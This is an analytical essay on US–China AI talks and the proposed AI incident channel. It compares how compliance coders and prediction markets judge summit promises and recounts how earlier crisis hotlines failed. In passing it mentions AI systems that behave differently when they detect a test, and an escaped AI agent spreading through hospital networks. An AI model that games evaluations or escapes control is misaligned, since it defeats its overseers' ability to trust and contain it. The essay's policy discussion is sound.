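Between the September summit and the AI talks planned for November 2026, VOA asked several American specialists about the incident channel and the next round. They included Triolo, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Sam Bresnick of CSET. VOA also reported remarks made elsewhere by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official. Chan had described his hopes at a Brookings event on 6 October, which China Daily covered. The last column of the table lists what an outsider could look for.

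| Expert | What would count as progress | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | A conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them | A meeting with AI risk on the agenda |
| Sisson | No breakthrough, but perhaps a modest agreement to build on | An undertaking that both governments report |
| Chan | A structured, continuing dialogue, and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents | A date for the next round and named contacts |
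| Triolo, on the channel in general | Domestic reporting rules, a shared threshold for warnings and dedicated technical staff | Published rules and staff in post |
| McGuire, on dialogue in general | Better understanding of the risks on both sides | Little that outsiders could see |

McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. VOA cited unnamed experts who said a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that the governments were serious.

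Most of these standards are low. Almost any competent meeting would satisfy Bresnick's, so satisfying it would be little evidence that AI had become safer. Chan's and Triolo's are more useful because the governments could clearly fail them. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu similarly suggested checking whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

The low standards partly reflect what the experts thought possible. Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms-control negotiators would need. Matt Sheehan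 of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, thought a realistic subject would be how to test systems that behave differently when they detect a test.

### When talks take the place of action

A government can agree to talk because it wants nothing to change. Kimmel lists several motives: to add an item to a thin summit statement, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. Long negotiations favour whichever side prefers things as they are. Officials can also put off a sanction or a safety law to protect the next meeting.

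In the early 1970s, for example, Senator Mike Mansfield wanted to bring home about half of the American troops in Europe. The Nixon administration opposed him partly by arguing that the United States should not withdraw troops for nothing when it could trade the withdrawal for concessions in talks with the Soviet bloc. Those talks opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement. They had given the administration an argument against withdrawal, but they had not reduced either side's forces.

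Defenders of dialogue point out that the successor talks produced a treaty by November 1990 that made deep cuts in tanks, artillery and aircraft, and that negotiators drew on what they had learned in Vienna. That experience may have saved them time, but 15 years was a long wait, and Gorbachev's willingness to cut forces was surely more important.

A better reply is that talking seldom stops a government from acting at home. Washington could require AI companies to report serious incidents while its officials discussed incidents with Beijing. Defenders also argue that critics judge too soon. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said on a Brookings podcast from Geneva that seven years of unofficial meetings had brought long periods without progress and then sudden gains. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the first official AI dialogue, in 2024, made no meaningful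 progress. Hass called it "shambolic" but blamed poor preparation, since the two sides had arrived expecting different agendas.

Poor preparation can excuse one meeting. If defenders explained away every barren round like this, though, no dialogue could ever fail. They seldom say what would change their minds, but the cases they rely on suggest some signs:

- One side raises the same complaint at several meetings and the other neither changes its conduct nor explains why. Lehman's evidence for the naval reviews was that complaints led to changes.
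- A government suspends the dialogue whenever relations worsen, as China did with several military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The value of a crisis contact depends on its surviving a crisis.
- After several rounds the two sides still have no common agenda or definition of an incident.
- Officials cite the talks as a reason to delay measures at home, and the talks produce nothing to replace them.

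The older cases also suggest roughly how long to wait for results. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was first amended within a year, and the SALT delegations took two and a half years to go from comparing views to concluding a treaty. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official AI talks. If their officials have not settled what counts as an incident by the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that the talks are still preparatory.

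## Compliance coders and forecasters fix the rule in advance

A deadline such as the end of 2027 is useful only if someone writes down in advance what must happen by then. Compliance coders and forecasters both work this way. Coders pick out the promises in a summit text and score each government on whether it kept them. Forecasters estimate the chance of a future event, and the site hosting their question must later declare whether the event happened.

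Compliance coders and forecasters write their criteria first because people tend to interpret ambiguous outcomes to suit themselves. After the Shenzhen meeting, someone who had predicted an agreement on military AI would be inclined to count Bessent's remark, while someone who had predicted none would point to the lack of a text. A rule agreed in October would have prevented that dispute. Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder for a government to get credit by exaggerating a modest result, and it lets researchers compare one year with another.

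People can still choose a bad rule. One that required a published text would have missed Robert Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey.

### What the G7 coders count as a promise

Since 1996, researchers at the University of Toronto have scored how well the G7, a group of seven large democracies and the European Union, keeps its promises. China is not a member, but they also score the G20, which includes both China and the United States. Two months after the G20's emergency summit in March 2020, they put compliance at 73% for China and 59% for the United States.

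The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be discrete, so coders split a promise to conserve energy and develop new sources into two. A commitment must also be precise enough to measure. "Growth" qualifies because economists measure it, but "peace" or "prosperity" alone usually doesn't. Finally, it must concern the future and bind the members or an institution they control, which excludes advice to other countries.

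A commitment must also bind the members politically, and coders judge this mainly by the verb. "Pledge", "will", "agree" and "intend to" normally qualify. "Welcome", "note" and "urge" do not, and "support" and "encourage" depend on the context. General aspirations and statements that a subject is important do not count.

Coders include two things that would matter a great deal for US–China announcements. They count a restated pledge as a new commitment each time, on the theory that it would otherwise lapse. They also count a promise to attend a meeting. If a leader promises to come to the next summit, the country earns full marks if the leader attends, partial marks if a deputy does, and a failing mark if it sends anyone more junior.

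Before scoring, one person writes guidelines for each commitment, defining its terms and describing what would earn each score. Analysts then look at what every government did before the next summit, usually about a year later. They give +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure.

Suppose that four governments score −1, 0, +1 and +1. The total is 1, and dividing by four gives an average of 0.25. To turn this into a percentage, the researchers add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100:

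(0.25 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 62.5%

That figure is an average of governments' scores, though it is easily misread as the share of the promise they kept. Two governments average 50% if each complies partially, or if one complies fully and the other not at all. If the promise is a mutual limit on AI, the second case is much worse because only one rival has restrained itself, so American and Chinese scores on such a promise should not be averaged.

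Coders also give −1 if they search thoroughly and find no evidence, so a military that quietly kept people in charge of its AI systems would fail. But a government that had already met the commitment before the summit gets +1 as long as it doesn't reverse course. This makes sense for a promise to ratify a treaty, which a government can do only once, but it also gives +1 to a government that promises to continue an existing practice.

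### The scores for AI

G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt, Goheen and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 of them on what governments had done by 1 June 2026. The average score was +0.61, or 80%. The coders did not apply the precision rule very strictly. The first commitment on their list reiterates the leaders' commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East, and scored +0.63.

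Two of the 20 commitments were directly about AI. In one, leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. In the other, they promised to adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains. Each scored +0.75, or 88%. The United States complied partially with the first and fully with the second.

Both promises are about using more AI. Governments that want their companies to use it have little reason to break these promises, so the 88% figure is poor evidence that the same governments would keep a limit on AI or report an embarrassing accident.

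The two are also a small sample. According to Scott's *G7 France*, just over 67% of the 70 technology commitments made in 2025, or about 47, concerned AI. Coders choose commitments mainly for importance and range of subject, but they may also prefer ones that governments can keep within a year and for which reliable information exists. Those preferences would make them less likely to choose any promise about secret military systems.

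In March 2026, John Kirton, who leads the Toronto work, tried to correct for easy promises. He sorted commitments by whether members promised to do more than before. The verbs "adopt", "implement" and "build" count as high ambition, and "reaffirm", "continue", "sustain" and "explore" count as low. He halved the scores of low-ambition commitments, so the promise to small firms falls from 88% to 44%, while the energy promise stays at 88%.

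Kirton applied the method to the interim scores for Kananaskis, which averaged 75% overall. Twelve high-ambition commitments averaged 78%, and eight low-ambition ones averaged 35% after halving. He concluded from these figures that governments had complied much less with the easier promises. But to fit the overall average, the low-ambition average before halving must have been about 70%, so the real gap was about 8 percentage points rather than 43.

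### The verb scale for human rights promises

Every few years, each member of the United Nations has its human rights record examined by other governments, in a process called the Universal Periodic Review. The other governments make recommendations, and the country under review accepts or merely notes each one. An accepted recommendation is close to a political commitment. The political scientist Edward McMahon devised a scale that sorts recommendations by how much action the verb requires:

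1. Minimal action, such as *share* information or *seek* help
2. Continuing action, such as *continue* or *maintain*
3. Considering action, such as *consider*, *explore* or *study*
4. General action, such as *promote*, *strengthen* or *ensure*
5. Specific action, such as *adopt*, *establish* or *ratify*

McMahon applied the scale in "The Universal Periodic Review: A Work in Progress" (2012) and found that governments accepted mild recommendations far more readily than those requiring a specific act. He also found that Western governments tended to ask for specific acts more often than African and Asian governments did. A bargaining theorist would expect the first finding, and it is a reason to be wary of a summit text full of "continue" and "explore", since governments find such verbs easiest to accept.

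The Toronto researchers took a similar view of "continue" long before Kirton's adjustment. Juricevic's *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (2000) classed "we will continue to" and "we reaffirm our commitment" as keeping things as they were.

Strong verbs may also go with better compliance. The Global Governance Program lists 29 climate commitments that the G20 made between 2009 and 2018. The 13 with strong verbs had an average compliance score of +0.61 (81%), and the 16 with weak verbs averaged +0.23 (61%). But leaders may save strong verbs for things they already intend to do. The researchers also moved some verbs between the groups after the compliance scores existed, which a rule fixed in advance is meant to prevent.

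A verb is only a rough guide, because a promise to continue refraining from something would be rated level 2 however hard it became to keep.

### How forecasting questions define an agreement

Forecasting sites have posted questions about several kinds of US–China agreement, and the rules for resolving them differ so much that one question could resolve as yes and another as no after the same summit.

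The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022) required only that the two governments announce a new, continuing dialogue centered on emerging technologies such as AI. The 80 forecasters still put the chance at 1% when the question closed.

Four years later Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, opened a market on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May 2026. Under the rules, as reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, a dialogue counted as a channel and an American announcement was enough by itself. The announcement had to be definitive, so expressions of openness did not count, but the channel never had to start operating. After Trump and Xi agreed that month to resume official AI talks, a trader could reasonably have argued that the market should resolve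 to yes.

A yes contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so its price in cents is roughly the market's estimate of the probability. *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?*, from the tracker Orrery, listed the price at 9 cents on 18 May, and Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit* listed it at 100 cents on 24 May. The market had therefore probably resolved as yes or was about to, although Orrery did not record a resolution.

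Polymarket had used almost the opposite rule for trade. Its 2025 market on a US–China trade deal required an official announcement by *both* governments and excluded informal ones, according to Struct. Orrery's *US-China trade deal in 2025?* lists the market as resolved yes.

Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025), on tariffs and export controls, also required both governments to acknowledge the agreement publicly. The question closed with an answer date of 11 June 2025, just after negotiators in London announced a framework for carrying out the truce they had reached in Geneva a month earlier. If that framework settled the question, a plan to implement an existing agreement was counted as a new agreement.

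Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting, used a much stricter test. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) concerns a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025 its forecasters gave a 19% chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040.

The most detailed rules are in *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026), a question written by an automated system for the play-money site Manifold. It requires the two governments to commit, by the end of 2027, to a shared, named set of AI safety tests, or to developing one whose technical basis they specify. A vague promise to work towards safety does not count. The governments can make the commitment in separate statements if these are nearly identical and appear within 24 hours of each other.

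Even these rules leave gaps. Senior officials must endorse the document, and the American examples are the Secretaries of State and Commerce and the National Security Advisor. Treasury Secretary Bessent would presumably qualify because he is a cabinet member, but the person resolving the question would have to decide that.

The table compares the rules. "Unclear" means that the wording does not settle the matter.

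| Question | A promise to hold talks | A restated pledge | One government's statement | An unwritten understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, technology dialogue | Yes, if the dialogue is new and continuing | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Polymarket, AI safety channel | Yes, for a dialogue | Unclear | Yes, if American | Yes, if Washington definitively announces a channel |
| Polymarket, trade deal | No | Unclear | No | Only if both officially announce it |
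| Good Judgment Open, trade | Unclear | Apparently yes | No | Perhaps, if both acknowledge it |
| Metaculus, AI treaty | No | Only in a treaty | No | No |
| Manifold, shared safety tests | No | No | No | No |

A question modelled on Polymarket's AI rules could have counted Bessent's account of the military understanding, but the trade rules would have excluded it unless Beijing had confirmed it. Anyone who quotes a probability of a "US–China AI deal" should therefore quote the rule too.

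### When the judge has a bet

There seems to be no public record of a dispute over how a forecasting question about a US–China AI agreement was resolved. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, does not appear to have listed such a question.

A dispute about another kind of agreement shows what could go wrong. In March 2025, about $7 million was at stake in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. The market resolved as yes although the two governments had reached no official agreement.

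A closer parallel is a 2026 prediction market on a "permanent" peace deal between the United States and Iran. The two governments had agreed on a memorandum with a 60-day ceasefire, which left Iran's nuclear programme and American sanctions for later talks. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reports that after the deadline Trump called the document "a memorandum of understanding" and said the United States might go back to shooting. Traders had a rule but disagreed about whether a temporary text could count as "permanent" and whether a leader's remark after the deadline should affect the answer.

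On Polymarket, people who hold a digital token called UMA vote to settle such disputes. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* reports concern that a small group of holders, who may also have bet on the result, can decide outcomes worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Barron's (2026) examined 50 Polymarket predictions settled by UMA votes and found that in 36 of them some voters had active bets on the outcome. In every case, those voters voted the way they had bet. Two voters did the same in a disputed market about Trump and Xi.

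Those voters may have sincerely believed in both the bet and the vote. But an advance rule is meant to stop people from choosing the reading that suits them, and it works badly if the judge gains from one reading. Academic coders at least have no money at stake in the score.

### Six sentences under each scheme

Suppose that Washington and Beijing publish this invented joint statement on 1 March 2027:

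1. The two sides welcome the growing recognition that AI should serve humanity.
2. They reaffirm their commitment that people, not AI systems, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.
3. They will hold the next round of their AI dialogue in Geneva in June 2027.
4. They will explore common methods for testing advanced AI models.
5. By 1 September 2027, each side will share with the other the name and telephone number of one official responsible for AI incidents.
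6. Each side will ensure that its major AI developers report serious incidents to their own government.

Compliance coders score individual sentences, while forecasting questions usually resolve based on the whole document. The table applies Polymarket's AI channel rules to each sentence as if it stood alone.

| Sentence | G7 manual | UN verb scale | Polymarket's AI channel rules | What a government would have to change |
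|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not a commitment | No level | No | Nothing |
| 2 | Commitment, low ambition | 2 | No | Nothing, if it already follows the rule |
| 3 | Commitment, low ambition | 5, as a specific act | Arguable, since the dialogue already exists | Its officials' travel plans |
| 4 | Commitment, low ambition | 3 | No | Very little |
| 5 | Commitment, high ambition | 1 for the verb, 5 for the act | Probably yes | It must choose an official |
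| 6 | Commitment, high ambition | 4 | No | In the United States, probably the law |

The schemes differ most on sentence 5. "Share" is among the weakest verbs on the UN scale, but the sentence includes an act, an actor and a date. The G7 coders would treat it as ambitious because it contains a new promise. That sentence alone could resolve the question on Polymarket.

Sentence 6 would require the most, but it ranks below a meeting in Geneva on the UN scale and does not count under Polymarket's rules.

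If Good Judgment Open's question were about AI instead of trade, its rule would count the whole document as a yes, because both governments published the text. Metaculus's rule requires a treaty and Manifold's requires a named set of tests, so both questions would resolve as no.

### Precise but trivial promises

Suppose that after a year both governments have kept every promise except the one in sentence 6. Each scores +1 on four commitments and −1 on the fifth, for an average of +0.6. That converts to 80%, the same as the G7's score for Kananaskis, even though both governments broke the only demanding promise.

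Kirton's adjustment helps, but governments still score higher by promising less. The two high-ambition promises, in sentences 5 and 6, average 50%. The three low-ambition promises score 100%, which he would halve, so the overall score falls to 50%. If the governments had left out sentence 6, they would have scored 100% before the adjustment and 62.5% after it.

The coders could apply every rule correctly and still produce these figures, and checking that two coders agree would not reveal the problem. That check is still useful because the G7 coders weigh all of a government's actions together before giving a score, and the Global Governance Program accepts that this involves judgement. If a second analyst often reached a different score, the first score would mean little.

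Raw agreement can flatter coders when most scores are the same. Of the 160 scores for Kananaskis, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and 9 were −1, or about 66%, 28% and 6%. Two analysts who handed out scores at random in those proportions would agree about half the time:

0.66² + 0.28² + 0.06² ≈ 0.52

Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If two analysts agreed on 80% of such scores, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which is respectable but leaves considerable room for dispute.

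Coders would agree most easily about sentence 5, because the telephone number either arrived or did not. They would disagree more about whether a government had "ensured" that companies reported "serious" incidents. A project that dropped promises its coders disagreed about would tend to keep the telephone number and drop the reporting rule.

A precise promise can still score badly. The lowest mark for Kananaskis, −0.38 or 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals, which required little more than writing a document. A system that detects when governments fail to do even that is useful. The telephone number could also matter a lot in an emergency, even though it is easy to provide.

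The coders lack an estimate, made before the summit, of what each government would have done anyway. Forecasters could supply one. They might estimate that, without any agreement, Washington has a 20% chance of requiring incident reports by March 2028 and a 90% chance of naming a contact. Coders could then give much more credit for keeping the promise to require reports. The estimates might be wrong, but nobody could adjust them afterwards to suit the result.

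## Does an agreement to talk or to open a channel count?

Since November 2023 the American and Chinese governments have announced official talks on AI at least three times, and two meetings are on the public record. In September 2026 they also promised to open an incident channel. This short record is enough to test how lawyers, bargaining theorists, arms-control analysts, diplomats and coders each interpret an agreement to talk.

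### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi did not ban AI from drones or from the control of nuclear weapons when they met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, although an earlier newspaper report had raised hopes that they would. According to the White House readout, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. The matching accounts show that both sides had agreed to talk, but neither account gave a date or an agenda.

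At the same summit, the two governments agreed to restore military contacts that China had cut off after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they named particular meetings. Defence officials held policy talks in January 2024, and the group on air and sea safety met in April. The American commander in the Pacific spoke to his Chinese counterpart that September. A year after Woodside, the military promises had produced more than the AI promise, partly because officials only had to restart meetings they already knew how to run.

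American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese. They issued no joint statement, though both governments called the talks constructive. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and that they wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Neither government announced a second round or any other next step.

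A Toronto coder would have to give both governments full marks for this. They had promised talks, and within six months they talked.

Little followed apart from the nuclear statement at Lima, and no second round of talks took place in 2025. Trump and Xi met in Busan that October. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI, telecoms fraud and infectious diseases among several possible areas of cooperation. The White House's list of results was about trade. A few days later the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels to keep incidents from escalating.

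### What 2026 added

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official AI talks, which the two countries had held before. Four months passed before anyone met. On Sunday 20 September, He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed trade in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Bessent was more enthusiastic, as the headline of CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) indicates.

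China's commerce ministry later described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, but outside those consultations. The New York talks were led by a vice-premier and a treasury secretary, who outrank the officials sent to Geneva and already had a reason to meet, since this was their eighth round on trade. Both facts make further AI rounds more likely. But a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI talks as well, and neither man specializes in AI.

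Bessent said the United States had also proposed in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The two statements can be reconciled because Trump was refusing to restrict American companies, and a channel for incident warnings doesn't restrict anyone.

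### The two September texts

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own list of results the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Clause | White House | China's State Council | Does the difference matter? |
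|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on "the establishment" of it | Hardly. The delegations had already met in New York |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" | Possibly, if anyone disputes what SI covers |
| The next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Yes, for anyone who has to judge whether the governments kept the promise |
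| The channel | They agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" | As for the purpose |

The passages follow the same order and use nearly the same words, which two press offices would not produce by chance, so officials must have settled the wording together. This is the best evidence of consent in the US–China AI record since Lima, and it passes the test of agreement even though neither president signed anything.

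The different names for the technology are mostly a matter of taste. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Beijing's text the next day still used "AI", so the agreement apparently did not cover what China publishes. Washington uses "super intelligence" for any AI, but in ordinary English the term means a system far more capable than any person. An official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing warning could therefore argue that a runaway customer-service program was not superintelligence.

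The conflicting dates are a more practical problem. A meeting on 20 October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. A meeting on 27 November would satisfy the Chinese text, and the American one only if "by November" includes the month itself. UDN gave a third version, that the delegations in New York had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter, which would allow any day up to 31 December.

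On the channel, the two governments left out nearly everything that someone building one would need to know:

- **The operator.** Neither text names an office at either end. It could be a treasury, a foreign ministry, a cybersecurity agency or an army.
- **The trigger.** The American proposal in New York concerned incidents related to national security. The published texts dropped that phrase and put nothing in its place.
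- **The content of a notice.** A warning could give the affected networks and the time of the escape, or it could say only that something had happened.
- **The start date.** The dialogue has a deadline and the channel has none.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at once, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had still not explained by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

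The Chinese side seems to have known that the channel lacked specifics. Someone involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a repost on a Chinese financial news site, lists what the account thought the two countries should settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast to report them, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It added that the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise. If the November talks settled even half of that list, the channel would be far more specific than it was in September.

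The agreement also commits both governments only to establish a channel, not to use it, so they could install and test a line, never send a warning, and still have kept their word.

### Greer's remark

Greer reportedly said at the end of the Washington summit that there were "no specific new AI developments". If that is accurate, the incident channel either was not new or did not count as a development, so the remark needs checking.

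The only report of it appears to be Mills (2026), *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, on a small website about AI. Mills did not say where or to whom Greer was speaking. The article is also wrong, or at least out of date, about the channel. It reports that the two sides agreed to *discuss* a notification mechanism, although the White House had announced nearly six hours earlier that they had agreed to *establish* one. Only an agreement to establish the mechanism counts as a commitment under the definitions used here. Mills was probably working from statements made before the fact sheet came out.

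Greer may well have said it anyway. He had attended the New York talks, so he knew what the delegations had discussed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met. Greer could truthfully have said that the leaders' meeting added nothing new on AI, because their officials had done the work four days earlier.

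The remark is weak evidence against the channel, and two matching government texts outweigh it. It comes from one unreliable report, and even if that report is accurate, the remark may refer only to what happened between Thursday and Friday.

### What Bessent said was agreed, and what he expected

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue with China as already existing and said the two governments had agreed to establish a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was repeating the two outcomes from September, not announcing new ones.

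Bessent used the words "we also expect" to introduce two more subjects, an exchange of testing practices and an exchange on how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. Neither appears in the September texts, and he did not claim that Beijing had accepted them. So China had demonstrably agreed to two of the four things he mentioned.

Readers could easily have missed the distinction. An AI-generated summary above the Reuters report stated that the new dialogue "will share testing methods and create a direct alert channel", presenting an expectation as a plan. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reported that the two countries were already establishing the channel. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, reported that the American side hoped to build it with China. The three accounts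 are compatible, because the governments agreed to the channel in September, had not finished it in November and hoped to make progress. But each account gives a different impression of how far work on the channel had got.

Treasury Secretary Bessent did not say whether the line was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). If two months' effort had produced a working hotline, he probably would have mentioned it.

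### The November round

UDN reported that the next round was set for 27 November and that the two teams had already discussed the agenda, participants and topics in person and online. It did not name the officials who had confirmed the date. Three days before the meeting was due, Caixin published a column in which Gilad Abiri argued that, since the two countries had agreed to discuss risks, they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

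By early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a second round, a list of participants, or an announcement that the channel had opened. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November is no substitute for a second round, because the dialogue is between delegations and the only AI result reported from the meeting was the unwritten understanding on military decisions.

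How much should anyone read into the silence? These governments usually publicise their meetings quickly. Chinese state media reported the New York talks by the next morning. The Board of Trade held its first session on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it within six days, as The Straits Times reported. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gave the round a 70% chance of taking place on 27 November, and thought that any round that did take place had a 90% chance of producing a public report within a week. If the week passes without one, the chance that the round took place falls to:

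(0.70 × 0.10) ÷ (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.19

On these assumptions, the round was probably delayed, although a quiet meeting between technical staff remains possible. A forecasting question that required confirmation by 30 November should resolve as no. A historian should record the round as "unconfirmed" and check again after the December G20 summit in Florida, which Xi was planning to attend.

If the round has slipped by a few weeks, the delay is weak evidence of either government's intentions, but it means they were late on the only part of the September texts that had a date.

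### Lines that exist and lines that are answered

An American official compared the planned channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, according to Mills. The September texts contain little compared with the memorandum that set up that hotline, which Washington and Moscow signed in June 1963. Its annex gave the route of the cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the number of teleprinters each side would supply. Each government also agreed to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened ten weeks after the signing.

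The United States and China have set up several lines since, and their record is worse.

| Line | Agreed | In use | When a crisis came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | June 1963 | August 1963 | Moscow used it on the first day of the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and Johnson replied |
| US–China presidential line | April 1998 | By mid-1998 | After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept Bill Clinton's call |
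| US–China defence telephone link | February 2008 | April 2008 | China's defence minister refused a call after the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 |
| US–China cybercrime hotline | September 2015 | Officials agreed its procedures in June 2016 | No well-known case |
| AI incident channel | September 2026 | Not announced | None yet |

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. American diplomats and officers spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, first saw a Chinese official about 12 hours after the collision, and China held the crew for 11 days. The presidential line and an agreement on maritime and air safety already existed, but neither authorized Chinese officials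 below the top leadership to say anything before the leaders had decided what had happened.

Immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart on the line that the two ministries had set up for crises. The Chinese ministry knew who was calling and declined. It explained a few days later that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The complaint was partly fair, since Austin called after the balloon was shot down rather than before. But a crisis line is of little use if one side will talk only when the atmosphere is good. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, had already complained in 2021 that when Americans tried the hotlines, the phone rang for hours in an empty room.

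The failures in 2001 and 2023 had different causes. In 2001 the people the Americans could reach were unable to answer, and a duty officer with a short script and permission to use it would have helped. In 2023 the minister refused to answer because taking the call would have looked like accepting the American version of events, a problem no duty officer could fix. Negotiators can make answering easier, though, by agreeing to send written notices to a technical office that returns a receipt within the hour. This commits the recipient to nothing and needs no minister. Washington and Moscow opened such offices in 1988, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where staff exchange routine notifications in agreed formats at all hours. The routine traffic also confirms every day that the line works.

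A 12-hour silence would do more harm in an AI incident than in either of those crises. The plane had landed and the balloon had been shot down by the time anyone called, but an escaped AI agent might still be moving through hospital networks. The two presidents also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported, so they presumably don't consider the existing lines adequate.

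### What each method concludes

| Method | The dialogue | The incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | No legal duty. The governments agreed to exchange views | A political commitment, because both accepted the same words. Still no legal duty |
| Bargaining theorists | It changes officials' diaries | Shallow so far. It could still work without penalties, since a government usually wants the other to believe an early warning |
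| Arms-control analysts | Easy to check, but only the fact of a meeting | Anyone on the line can test it. Hidden incidents would stay hidden |
| Diplomats | A result, if the rounds continue and the two sides agree on definitions | A result once it survives a bad week in relations |
| Coders | A commitment, kept if the round took place in November | A commitment, so far scored as work in progress |
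| Forecasters | Depends on the rule | Already a yes under Polymarket's old rules, a no under any rule that requires the line to work |

The diplomats make the best case for the dialogue. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", and the calls of 2001 might have gone better if the people involved had already known one another. But two meetings in three years are not yet a habit. Until the meetings settle something, the dialogue counts as talks about talks, however senior the participants.

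The channel rates higher. It meets the definition of a commitment because two governments have promised, in matching words, to create an identifiable thing. The promise is also partly new. American and Chinese officials could already call each other about a cyberattack, and the cybercrime hotline was meant for roughly that, but neither government had promised a line for accidents that an AI system causes without orders. But the promise is worded so loosely that a shared email address might satisfy it.

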